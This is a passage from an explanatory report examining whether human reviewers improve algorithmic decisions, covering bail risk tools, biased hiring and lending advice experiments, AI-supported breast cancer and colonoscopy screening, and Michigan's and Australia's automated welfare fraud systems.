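- **Preventing serious crime.** Judges might not care much about missed court dates. But the results were similar when the authors counted only new arrests or only violent ones. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool.
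- **Racial fairness.** Judges might accept more misconduct in return for smaller racial gaps. About a third of judges did produce smaller gaps than the tool between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. But the judges who predicted better also tended to be fairer.
- **Favouring certain defendants.** The authors repeated the analysis by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool.

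These tests make it unlikely that different aims explain the whole result. They cannot detect mercy towards the mother in the example, because the authors did not compare defendants by family circumstances. The authors accept that if judges have such motives, the study still shows that they fall short of what the law requires, but not necessarily that they predict badly.

There is good evidence that judges also respond to the pressure of re-election. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

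### What a recommendation adds to a score

Fear of blame could explain that pattern. McKay explains that the public sees a bail judge's mistake only when the judge was lenient. A recommendation to release might therefore protect judges by letting them share the blame.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) tested this idea with about 131,000 cases from Kentucky. The state's tool gave defendants up to 24 points. Court officers phoned judges with the details of each case and could tell them whether the defendant was low risk (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011 a new law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

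After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Judges could already hear the risk level before the law, which suggests that recommendations influence decisions by more than the prediction they convey.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored. To account for this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Comparing the jump in lenient decisions there before and after the law suggests that judges were already using the label in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the high-risk cut-off.

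A simpler check supports this. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors, even though the label gave judges no information they didn't already have.

The study shows convincingly that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information, but it is less conclusive about why. The results are consistent with judges wanting to share blame, respecting the legislature's wishes, or being reluctant to give a reason on every call. Even with the recommendation, judges demanded money bail from about half of the defendants it covered.

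Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Kentucky's experience also complicates that overall finding, because the effect may depend heavily on what the court attaches to the score. But Albright measured how lenient the judges' decisions were, not how accurate.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) tested accuracy directly in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that calculates risk from age and criminal history. A judge decided whether to require cash bail or release the defendant on a signature, with no deposit. The judge saw the tool's recommendation only in randomly selected cases. The published analysis covers 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

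The judge could make two kinds of error: releasing someone on a signature who was then arrested again, or demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second kind, but randomization lets researchers compare how often it happened with and without the tool. Suppose each group contains 100 defendants. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number who would stay out of trouble, though nobody knows that number. If the judge releases 60 of those people on a signature with the tool and 57 without it, about three fewer people face needless cash bail with the tool.

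Seeing the recommendation made the judge about 6 percentage points more likely to agree with it, but it did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The rates of both kinds of error stayed about the same, with no significant change in either.

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results it could have produced. Even in the best case, the tool would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did. The researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model that newer systems have far surpassed, and it was also too harsh.

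The paper describes both systems as less accurate than the judge, but the judge is clearly better than the tool only if needless bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better. The tool did not clearly differ from the judge in how many people it would have released who were then arrested again.

### Why the two bail studies disagree

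The Wisconsin judge seems to have done better than the tool, while most of the mid-Atlantic judges did worse than theirs. The findings may conflict largely because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the mid-Atlantic tool to release as many people as each judge did, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Wisconsin tool's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. A tool can rank defendants well by risk and still recommend cash bail for too many of them if its cut-off is too low.

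The studies also measured different things. In the mid-Atlantic city, a defendant who paid bail counted as released, and missing court counted as misconduct. In Wisconsin, requiring cash bail counted as the harsh decision whether or not the defendant paid, and only new criminal activity counted as misconduct in the main results. The tools differed too, as the mid-Atlantic city had developed and tested its own on local defendants.

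A trial with a single judge cannot show what a typical judge would do. If one judge in ten can outperform a tool, the judge in the trial may be one of them.

The two studies also differ in what they can show about oversight. Every judge in the mid-Atlantic study saw the score, so that study cannot show whether seeing it improved their decisions. The Wisconsin trial did test this and found no benefit for its judge. Both results could hold in the same court, because showing judges a score might not improve their decisions even if following the score would produce better decisions than most of them make. To find out whether the studies conflict about how well software would perform alone, researchers could adjust the Wisconsin tool until it recommended cash bail as often as the judge imposed it, then compare their errors again.

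## Hiring and lending: can reviewers stop a biased system from discriminating?

When a risk score is wrong about a particular child or defendant, a reviewer may find the reason in that person's file. Discrimination is harder to catch one case at a time. If software ranks a man above a woman for a job, he may be the better candidate. The bias shows up only across many such comparisons, and a reviewer who fills one vacancy sees few of them. Yet European law, including the EU's AI Act, relies partly on human oversight to prevent discrimination by software that helps choose employees and borrowers.

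The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight can stop a biased system from discriminating. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

### Twelve pairs of applicants

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries to act as applicants. Each applicant simulated work by adding up sets of four numbers for five minutes, and borrowing by deciding how much to repay a banker whose loan of 100 points had grown to 300. On average they got 61 sums right and repaid 108 points.

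The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The discriminatory version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score from a short questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had the fair one and a third had the discriminatory one. This is an example of what the last group saw, with the AI's grades as plus, minus and equals signs:

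| | Applicant A | Grade | Applicant B | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male | ++ | Female | −− |
| Age | 18–34 | + | 35–54 | = |
| Nationality | German | + | Italian | − |
| Education | Middle | = | Low | = |
| Income | High | ++ | High | ++ |
| Interview | Low | − | Low | − |
| **Overall** | | **+** | | **−** |

The fair AI gave no grade for gender or nationality, but the professionals could still see both.

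The choices affected what both professionals and applicants earned. Personnel professionals earned 4 points for each sum that one of their chosen applicants had solved correctly, minus a wage of 100 points. Bankers received whatever their borrower had repaid. At €4.30 per 100 points, the average payment was €6.00 for personnel professionals and €4.40 for bankers. Applicants earned a bonus only if a professional chose them.

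Before making their choices, the professionals stated which traits mattered to them and which kind of applicant they favoured. The researchers also told them whether their AI considered gender and nationality, and that they were free to ignore its grades. They warned users of the discriminatory version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

### Ignored advice, and bias that still got through

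The professionals followed even the AI's strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. To the researchers' surprise, they followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Afterwards, they rated the two as equally fair.

The AI's advice still shifted the professionals' choices. Without an AI, they chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. That slight preference disappeared with the fair AI. With the discriminatory AI, it became a bias against women, according to the team's earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). The longer report supports a shift towards men but finds that the AI's gender grades had only a marginal influence. The evidence on nationality is stronger. The discriminatory AI graded Germans above Italians,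 and the professionals who used it chose Italians less often.

AI advice that people mostly ignore can still push their decisions in one direction. Two summaries from the JRC's EU Policy Lab can therefore both be true, although they can seem to contradict each other. *Fair decision-making* (2024) says that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

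Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the professionals' behaviour to algorithm aversion, because the professionals rejected advice that would have earned them more. Their choices were no better than random, and having an AI did not improve them. Bankers with the discriminatory AI chose borrowers who repaid about 110 points on average, while the borrowers it recommended repaid 120. The AI's advantage may be overstated, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

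Aversion did not stop the bias because the professionals did not single out the discriminatory part of the advice to reject. Suppose an AI recommends the man in 1,000 pairs of equally good applicants, and reviewers follow it 55% of the time. They choose 550 men and 450 women. The AI alone would choose 1,000 men, so the reviewers make the outcome much less biased, but it still favors men. They also lose most of the AI's good advice. To stop the discrimination and keep the benefit, reviewers would have to reject the AI's grades for gender and nationality while using its other grades.

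The payments gave the professionals little reason to choose fairly. They earned money for picking applicants who performed well, whether or not the choice was fair, and leaving out gender and nationality reduced the hiring model's measured accuracy from 91% to 85%. Real employers may create the same incentive if they judge recruiters only by how well new staff perform.

The fair AI did not end discrimination either, because the professionals more often chose the kind of applicant they had said they favoured, with or without an AI. The researchers also tested whether accurate advice could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. For example, a manager might hire a woman only if she is at least two points better than the man. If she deserves a 7 and he deserves a 6, a manager with accurate advice would see that she is only one point ahead and reject her. Without that advice, the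 manager might misjudge them as an 8 and a 5 and hire her. The experiment found no sign of this effect, since the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with either AI or with none.

### Why a reviewer might let discrimination pass

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals. When the employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the employer first. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it matched company strategy. One German interviewee said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their employer had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

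We can't tell from thirteen volunteers how common these attitudes are. But their attitudes suggest that some reviewers could recognise discrimination and still do nothing about it, because they think their job is to carry out the employer's policy. Training these reviewers to spot bias would not solve that problem.

The experiment was also much simpler than real recruitment. Adding numbers is a narrow test of a worker, and the professionals had only six traits to judge by. In follow-up workshops, participants questioned the choice of traits, including the use of income in hiring. They also valued interviews for details that a one-word rating cannot convey. A recruiter who can read a full CV and meet the applicant might find better reasons to disagree with an AI.

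However, the researchers had told these professionals that the AI discriminated and on which traits, which real reviewers often don't know. If bias gets past people who were warned about it, it may get past unsuspecting reviewers more easily.

### Screeners who did not know about the bias

Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a study of 528 people in the United States. The participants came from an online panel and did not have to be recruiters. They had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two White men and two men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic) were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications and served as an attention check. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates therefore had to pick two from one racial group and one from the other.

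The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves but presented them as an AI's. The moderately biased recommendations either copied or reversed the racial preferences the team had measured in real language models. The severely biased ones included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers did not mention bias and told participants they wanted to know whether AI recommendations resembled people's choices and made decisions more efficient.

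These are the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner:

| AI recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
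| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without advice, participants favoured each racial group about equally often. With moderately biased advice, they reproduced the AI's preference almost exactly. When the AI recommended only candidates from one group, participants favoured the other group in 9–15% of decisions across high- and low-status jobs.

These figures may slightly overstate agreement. The researchers excluded 15% of the original decisions because participants had picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. They then dropped another 429 decisions because of an error in how often the AI recommended each group. However, these exclusions are unlikely to explain such a large shift.

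People who thought poorly of the AI were still influenced by it. When severely biased advice favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who called the recommendations poor became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates. Asking staff what they think of an AI therefore cannot tell an employer whether they are resisting it. Similarly, the JRC team found that professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it.

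One possible remedy is to have reviewers take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they screen candidates. Participants who did so chose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes up to 13 percentage points more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The result justifies another study but is weak support for giving recruiters such tests.

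### Why the résumé screeners deferred more

HR Dive quotes Wilson as saying that people went along with the AI's bias unless it was obvious. The professionals in the JRC study deferred less, but the warning in that study cannot be the main reason. The researchers told those with the fair AI that it would not lead them to discriminate, and they ignored its advice just as often as those who were warned.

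The difference in candidates probably matters more. The American participants chose among equally qualified people, so they could use the AI as a tiebreaker and seemed to lose nothing by following it. The JRC's applicants differed in ways that gave the professionals grounds to disagree with the AI. The professionals had also just stated their own preferences, which may have made them less open to advice. In Douglas County, social workers who formed a view before seeing the risk score often dismissed scores that contradicted it.

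Time pressure may also have contributed, since four minutes for five résumés leaves little time to reconsider. Professional experience is a less convincing explanation, because hiring experience made no detectable difference among the American participants, although few of them may have had as much as the JRC's professionals. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

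The headline percentages also measure different things. The JRC's 55% is how often professionals chose an applicant whom the AI had graded two levels higher. The American study's 90% is how often participants favoured the same racial group as the AI, whether or not they chose the exact people it recommended.

### What happens in real recruitment

Older field evidence suggests that managers who overrule software often make hiring worse. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often went against the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. The researchers concluded that many overrides came from bias or mistakes rather than better knowledge of the applicants. But how long workers stay does not show whether managers treated different groups fairly.

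Human recruiters are not always fairer than software. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a 2022 field study by Pisanelli in which automated CV screening cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with human screening.

Newer evidence from Denmark is more favourable to human review. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI has offered them a list of 100 candidates at the start of each search. Recruiters can use or skip this list, then run their own searches.

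The study divides women's chance of selection by men's. A ratio of 1 means that women and men in the database have the same chance, and 0.8 means that women's chance is 20% lower.

| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| *Vacancies where recruiters used the AI's list* | |
| AI's top choices, without review | 0.71 |
| People recruiters contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| People recruiters found afterwards by searching | 0.88 |
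| Everyone contacted | 0.85 |
| *Vacancies where recruiters skipped the list* | |
| Everyone contacted | 0.81 |

Recruiters closed a little over a quarter of the AI's gender gap by choosing from the list themselves. Their own searches narrowed it further, and the two steps together closed about half of it. Searching probably helped because recruiters could find women in the database whom the AI had left off the list. Neither the American participants nor the JRC's professionals had that option.

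Kaya and Bogers's suggestion that seeing the AI's list made recruiters fairer is less certain, because recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. The AI's top choices had a ratio of 0.71 for vacancies where recruiters used the list and 0.70 across all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. Much of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 could therefore come from the vacancies themselves.

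The ratio also doesn't show how much of the gap is discrimination, because it compares all the women and men in the database, whether or not they suit the job. The mix of occupations probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since men still had the advantage within 85% of job categories. Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired, so the study can't show whether the more balanced contacts led to more balanced hiring.

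The study also doesn't show that the recruiters noticed any bias. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in its search results. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps unconsciously. The recruiters may instead have judged experience and skills differently from the AI, and so chosen more women without trying to.

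## Breast cancer screening: changing what the human reader does

The reviewers in the previous sections mostly worked case by case, comparing a score or recommendation with what they could see themselves. A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening also changed the process around the reviewer, using software to decide which scans needed two human readers and which needed one.

### Two readers for every scan

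Screening programmes regularly invite women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. European programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each scan and decide whether to clear the woman or recall her for more tests. Difficult cases can go to a consensus meeting, where in Sweden two radiologists look at the scan again and decide together.

German radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Double reading in the Swedish trial found about five cancers per 1,000 women, so a radiologist there might read 200 scans for each cancer found. Bainbridge expected attention to fail under such conditions.

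Two readers still miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Germany's programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists, which makes it hard to sustain a second reading of every normal scan.

### How radiologists respond to wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed an AI had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

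| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got most of the misleading cases wrong. They averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

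The last column is a catch rate, and the false override rate is 100% minus the column before it. At these rates, if 30 out of 100 suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists would correct about 14 of them and wrongly change about 12 of the 70 correct ones. The inexperienced radiologists would correct 6 and wrongly change 14, so their review would leave more errors than accepting every suggestion.

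The experiment was a harsh test because, after ten correct suggestions, nearly a third of the rest were wrong. It also compared how people did with right and wrong suggestions, rather than with and without AI. The gap between the two overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, since some of it must come from right suggestions helping people.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's NHS screening programme read 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

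When the AI wrongly marked a normal scan, however, the readers were more likely to clear it than they had been without AI (39% against 21%). The AI attached a suspicion score to each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI marked three areas of a normal scan but scored none above 35%. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm on that scan without AI, and two did so with it.

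Eye-tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on scans with missed cancers, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This difference is small compared with a 32-point drop in detection. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

The study was small, two-thirds of the scans showed cancer, and everyone read without AI first. But together with the earlier experiment, it is strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead even experienced radiologists.

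### Sorting scans by risk

The Swedish trial, called MASAI, ran at four screening sites from April 2021 to December 2022. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to a process that began with software. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the new process worked:

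1. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that roughly a tenth of scans would get each score.
2. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9. Two read those that scored 10, which turned out to be 7% of the total.
3. Radiologists could see the score from the start. On scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it kept these marks hidden until the radiologist turned them on. The instructions were to do so at the end of the reading.
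4. The riskiest 1% or so carried an extra warning. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

At least one radiologist therefore still read every scan, and the software could not clear or recall anyone by itself. The table combines the trial's results with the later count of interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

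| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The new process found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The 44% is a reduction in readings, not hours, so the time saved could be smaller if AI makes each reading slower. In the British study, readers took 25 seconds over a scan with no marks and 34 seconds over one with four or more, though scans with many marks may just have been harder to read.

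The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because dropping the second reader could mean that more cancers are missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41), with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the new process narrowly passed. The trial is good evidence that removing most second readings did not cause a large rise in missed cancers, but it does not establish that missed cancers fell.

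### What the extra cancers mean

The process with AI found 76 more cancers at screening but, based on the rates, led to only about 11 fewer interval cancers. So most of the extra cancers probably would not have been found before the next screening. Some would have grown by then and become harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them is overdiagnosis and leads to needless treatment.

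Hernström and colleagues see reassuring signs in the types of cancer found. Of the additional cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue. Most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group had 16 cancers of the aggressive triple-negative type, compared with 6 in the other group. Among cancers still confined to the milk ducts, the number of the lowest grade did not increase.

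But the biggest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel interprets the results as suggesting real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The panel may be right, but the evidence so far can't settle the question. If early detection helped these women, later screening rounds should find fewer advanced cancers among them.

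The same uncertainty affects the trial's figures for sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Harmless cancers count as successes in this calculation, so overdiagnosis would make the AI look better.

### How radiologists can be misled and still find more cancers

The laboratory studies measure what happens when the software is wrong, whereas MASAI measures the total result over tens of thousands of scans, including all those where the software was right. Radiologists can therefore do badly when the software is wrong and still achieve good results overall.

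The harm from automation bias depends heavily on how often the software is wrong, which a laboratory test with planted or selected errors cannot show. Suppose readers' detection falls by 32 percentage points on cancers the software misses, as in the British study. If the software misses 10% of cancers, this lowers overall detection by 3.2 points, and readers need to gain more than 3.6 points on the other 90% to detect more cancers overall. If it misses 35%, as in the test set that Taib and colleagues deliberately filled with hard cases, they need to gain more than 17 points on the rest.

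MASAI's designers wanted the software to influence the radiologists, so they showed the risk score early to create what they call a "beneficial bias". A low score should make a radiologist less likely to raise a false alarm, and a high score should make them search harder. The software's marks stayed hidden at first so that the radiologist could search the image unprompted, then check for anything overlooked. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends forming a reading before opening any AI output, as the easiest protection against anchoring on its answer. Douglas County's social workers also formed a view first, but then often dismissed the score. MASAI's mix of an early score and late marks may partly avoid both anchoring and dismissal, although nobody has tested the two parts separately.

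The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women whose scans carried the extra warning, despite their instructions. We don't know how many of these decisions were right, but a larger share of all recalls led to a cancer diagnosis with AI (30.5%) than without it (25.5%). Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists need the final say to keep false positives low. The result is consistent with that, but the trial had no group in which the software decided alone.

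The main risk is that the software gives a cancer a low score, because then only one person reads the mammogram, and the score gives that person a reason to expect nothing. Invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, may be an example. Radiologists found 31 of them with AI and 40 without. The difference could be due to chance, and an earlier study did not find that software tends to score these cancers low, but it is worth checking whether the same difference appears in other programmes.

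Sorting cases by risk saves effort only if the score accurately identifies the cases that need more attention. The Colorado hotline scores were calculated without the report that had just come in, so they would be a poor way to decide which reports deserve a second look. In MASAI, by contrast, the software analysed the same image as the radiologists.

It is also unclear how much each change contributed. Two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, used AI as an additional check and found only 4–5% more cancers. Hernström and colleagues suggest MASAI did better because its radiologists had the AI's information while reading, or because the software was different. MASAI also tested one product with 16 mostly experienced radiologists, in a country that recalls few women.

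### Do doctors get worse without the AI?

When screening relies on fewer human readers, those readers need to stay skilled. The most direct evidence on deskilling comes from another kind of screening, colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can highlight possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days afterwards. The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4%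 (145 of 648). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

The drop is worrying, but the study was observational and a lot else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), says the extra workload could explain the decline. Patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, because the records lacked a reason for more than a third of the colonoscopies.

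The results with AI switched on add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, no better than they had done without AI a few months earlier. They may have become less careful even with the software running. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the detection rates both with and without AI and mean that deskilling caused less of the decline. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination did not change.

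Even if AI caused the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. These doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and were still doing many without AI, so they are unlikely to have lost their skill through lack of practice in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it.

Two other studies did not find a decline:

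- **Norway.** Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The share in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm was 29.7% before and 30.0% after.
- **Japan.** Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that had AI in half its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the other rooms did not decline.

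Neither study exactly replicates the Polish one. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, whereas the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect might fade once the AI is gone. AI had also made no detectable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they used it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Japanese arrangement was closer to the Polish one, but doctors can improve with practice over three years, which could hide some harm. On balance, the Polish result is a good reason to run a randomized trial, but it is weak evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills.

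Loss of unaided skill could also have affected MASAI's results, because the same radiologists read scans for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI lowers doctors' performance in the AI-free half of colonoscopy trials and so exaggerates the software's benefit. If the same happened in MASAI, the trial underestimates how well ordinary double reading works. One way to check would be to compare the control group's results with those from the same clinics before the trial. Either way, screening programmes will need radiologists who can work unaided, because software can fail. MASAI's could not analyse 342 of the scans assigned to it, and those went back to standard double reading.

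## Welfare payments: human checks removed, weakened or left to the claimant

In the Swedish screening trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Several welfare agencies have relied on people much less. Michigan used software to accuse benefit claimants of fraud without anyone reading the file, and Australia left recipients to prove that their debts were wrong. Dutch and Polish officials handled individual cases, but their working conditions made it hard to reject the software's results. Britain's benefits department now relies on a human decision to protect claimants from its fraud model, and has published some figures on how that works.

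### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud, and it decided many cases without human involvement. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, who had a part-time job and had to report her pay every week. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment. The employer reported her actual pay for each week, the figures did not match, and MiDAS issued a fraud finding. Martin took a year and a half to overturn it and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

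The state later reviewed its fraud findings from this period. These are the final results for people who had not appealed, from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the state reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

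The better-known figure of 93%, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. That review cleared 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

Both groups contain only people who received a penalty, so the table leaves out cases in which an investigator read the file and cleared the claimant. The drop from 85% to 44% therefore does not measure the effect of human review or the number of errors the investigators caught.

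Suppose investigators received 100 accusations as unreliable as the software's own, 85 wrong and 15 right, and upheld all 15 right ones. If 44% of the accusations they upheld were wrong, they must have rejected about 73 of the 85 wrong ones, or 86%. But the software may have sent investigators a different kind of case, in which only 44% of the accusations were wrong to begin with. Investigators could then have upheld every accusation and produced the same figure.

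In most of the reversed cases, claimants had still received benefits they were not entitled to, but they had not intended to commit fraud. A person may be able to help judge intent, because they can ask the claimant what happened. In the cases with staff involvement, the agency had also been in contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017).

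But staff involvement did not protect claimants from a bad rule. Partway through the review, the state had re-examined 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of those reversals to the agency's practice of averaging a person's quarterly wages over every week of the quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks and then lost the job therefore seemed to have been working while claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

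All other causes combined led to reversals in only about 13% of the cases reviewed by then. An investigator who applied the averaging rule carefully would have repeated the software's mistake. Some of these people may still have committed fraud, because the agency reversed such findings when employers didn't supply weekly figures, as was often the case.

Appeals corrected few of the errors. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from this period, about 7% of the total. The state eventually reversed roughly 44,000 of the findings that nobody had appealed, about 70% of them.

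Since August 2015, trained staff have decided every fraud case. In Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), a lawyer says people call daily with problems similar to the old ones. Those calls suggest the change did not solve everything, but they don't measure how often staff get it wrong.

### Robodebt: averaging a year's income

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake over a longer period. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The government compared the earnings that recipients had reported with annual totals from tax office records. When the two did not match, the scheme often spread the annual total evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the result.

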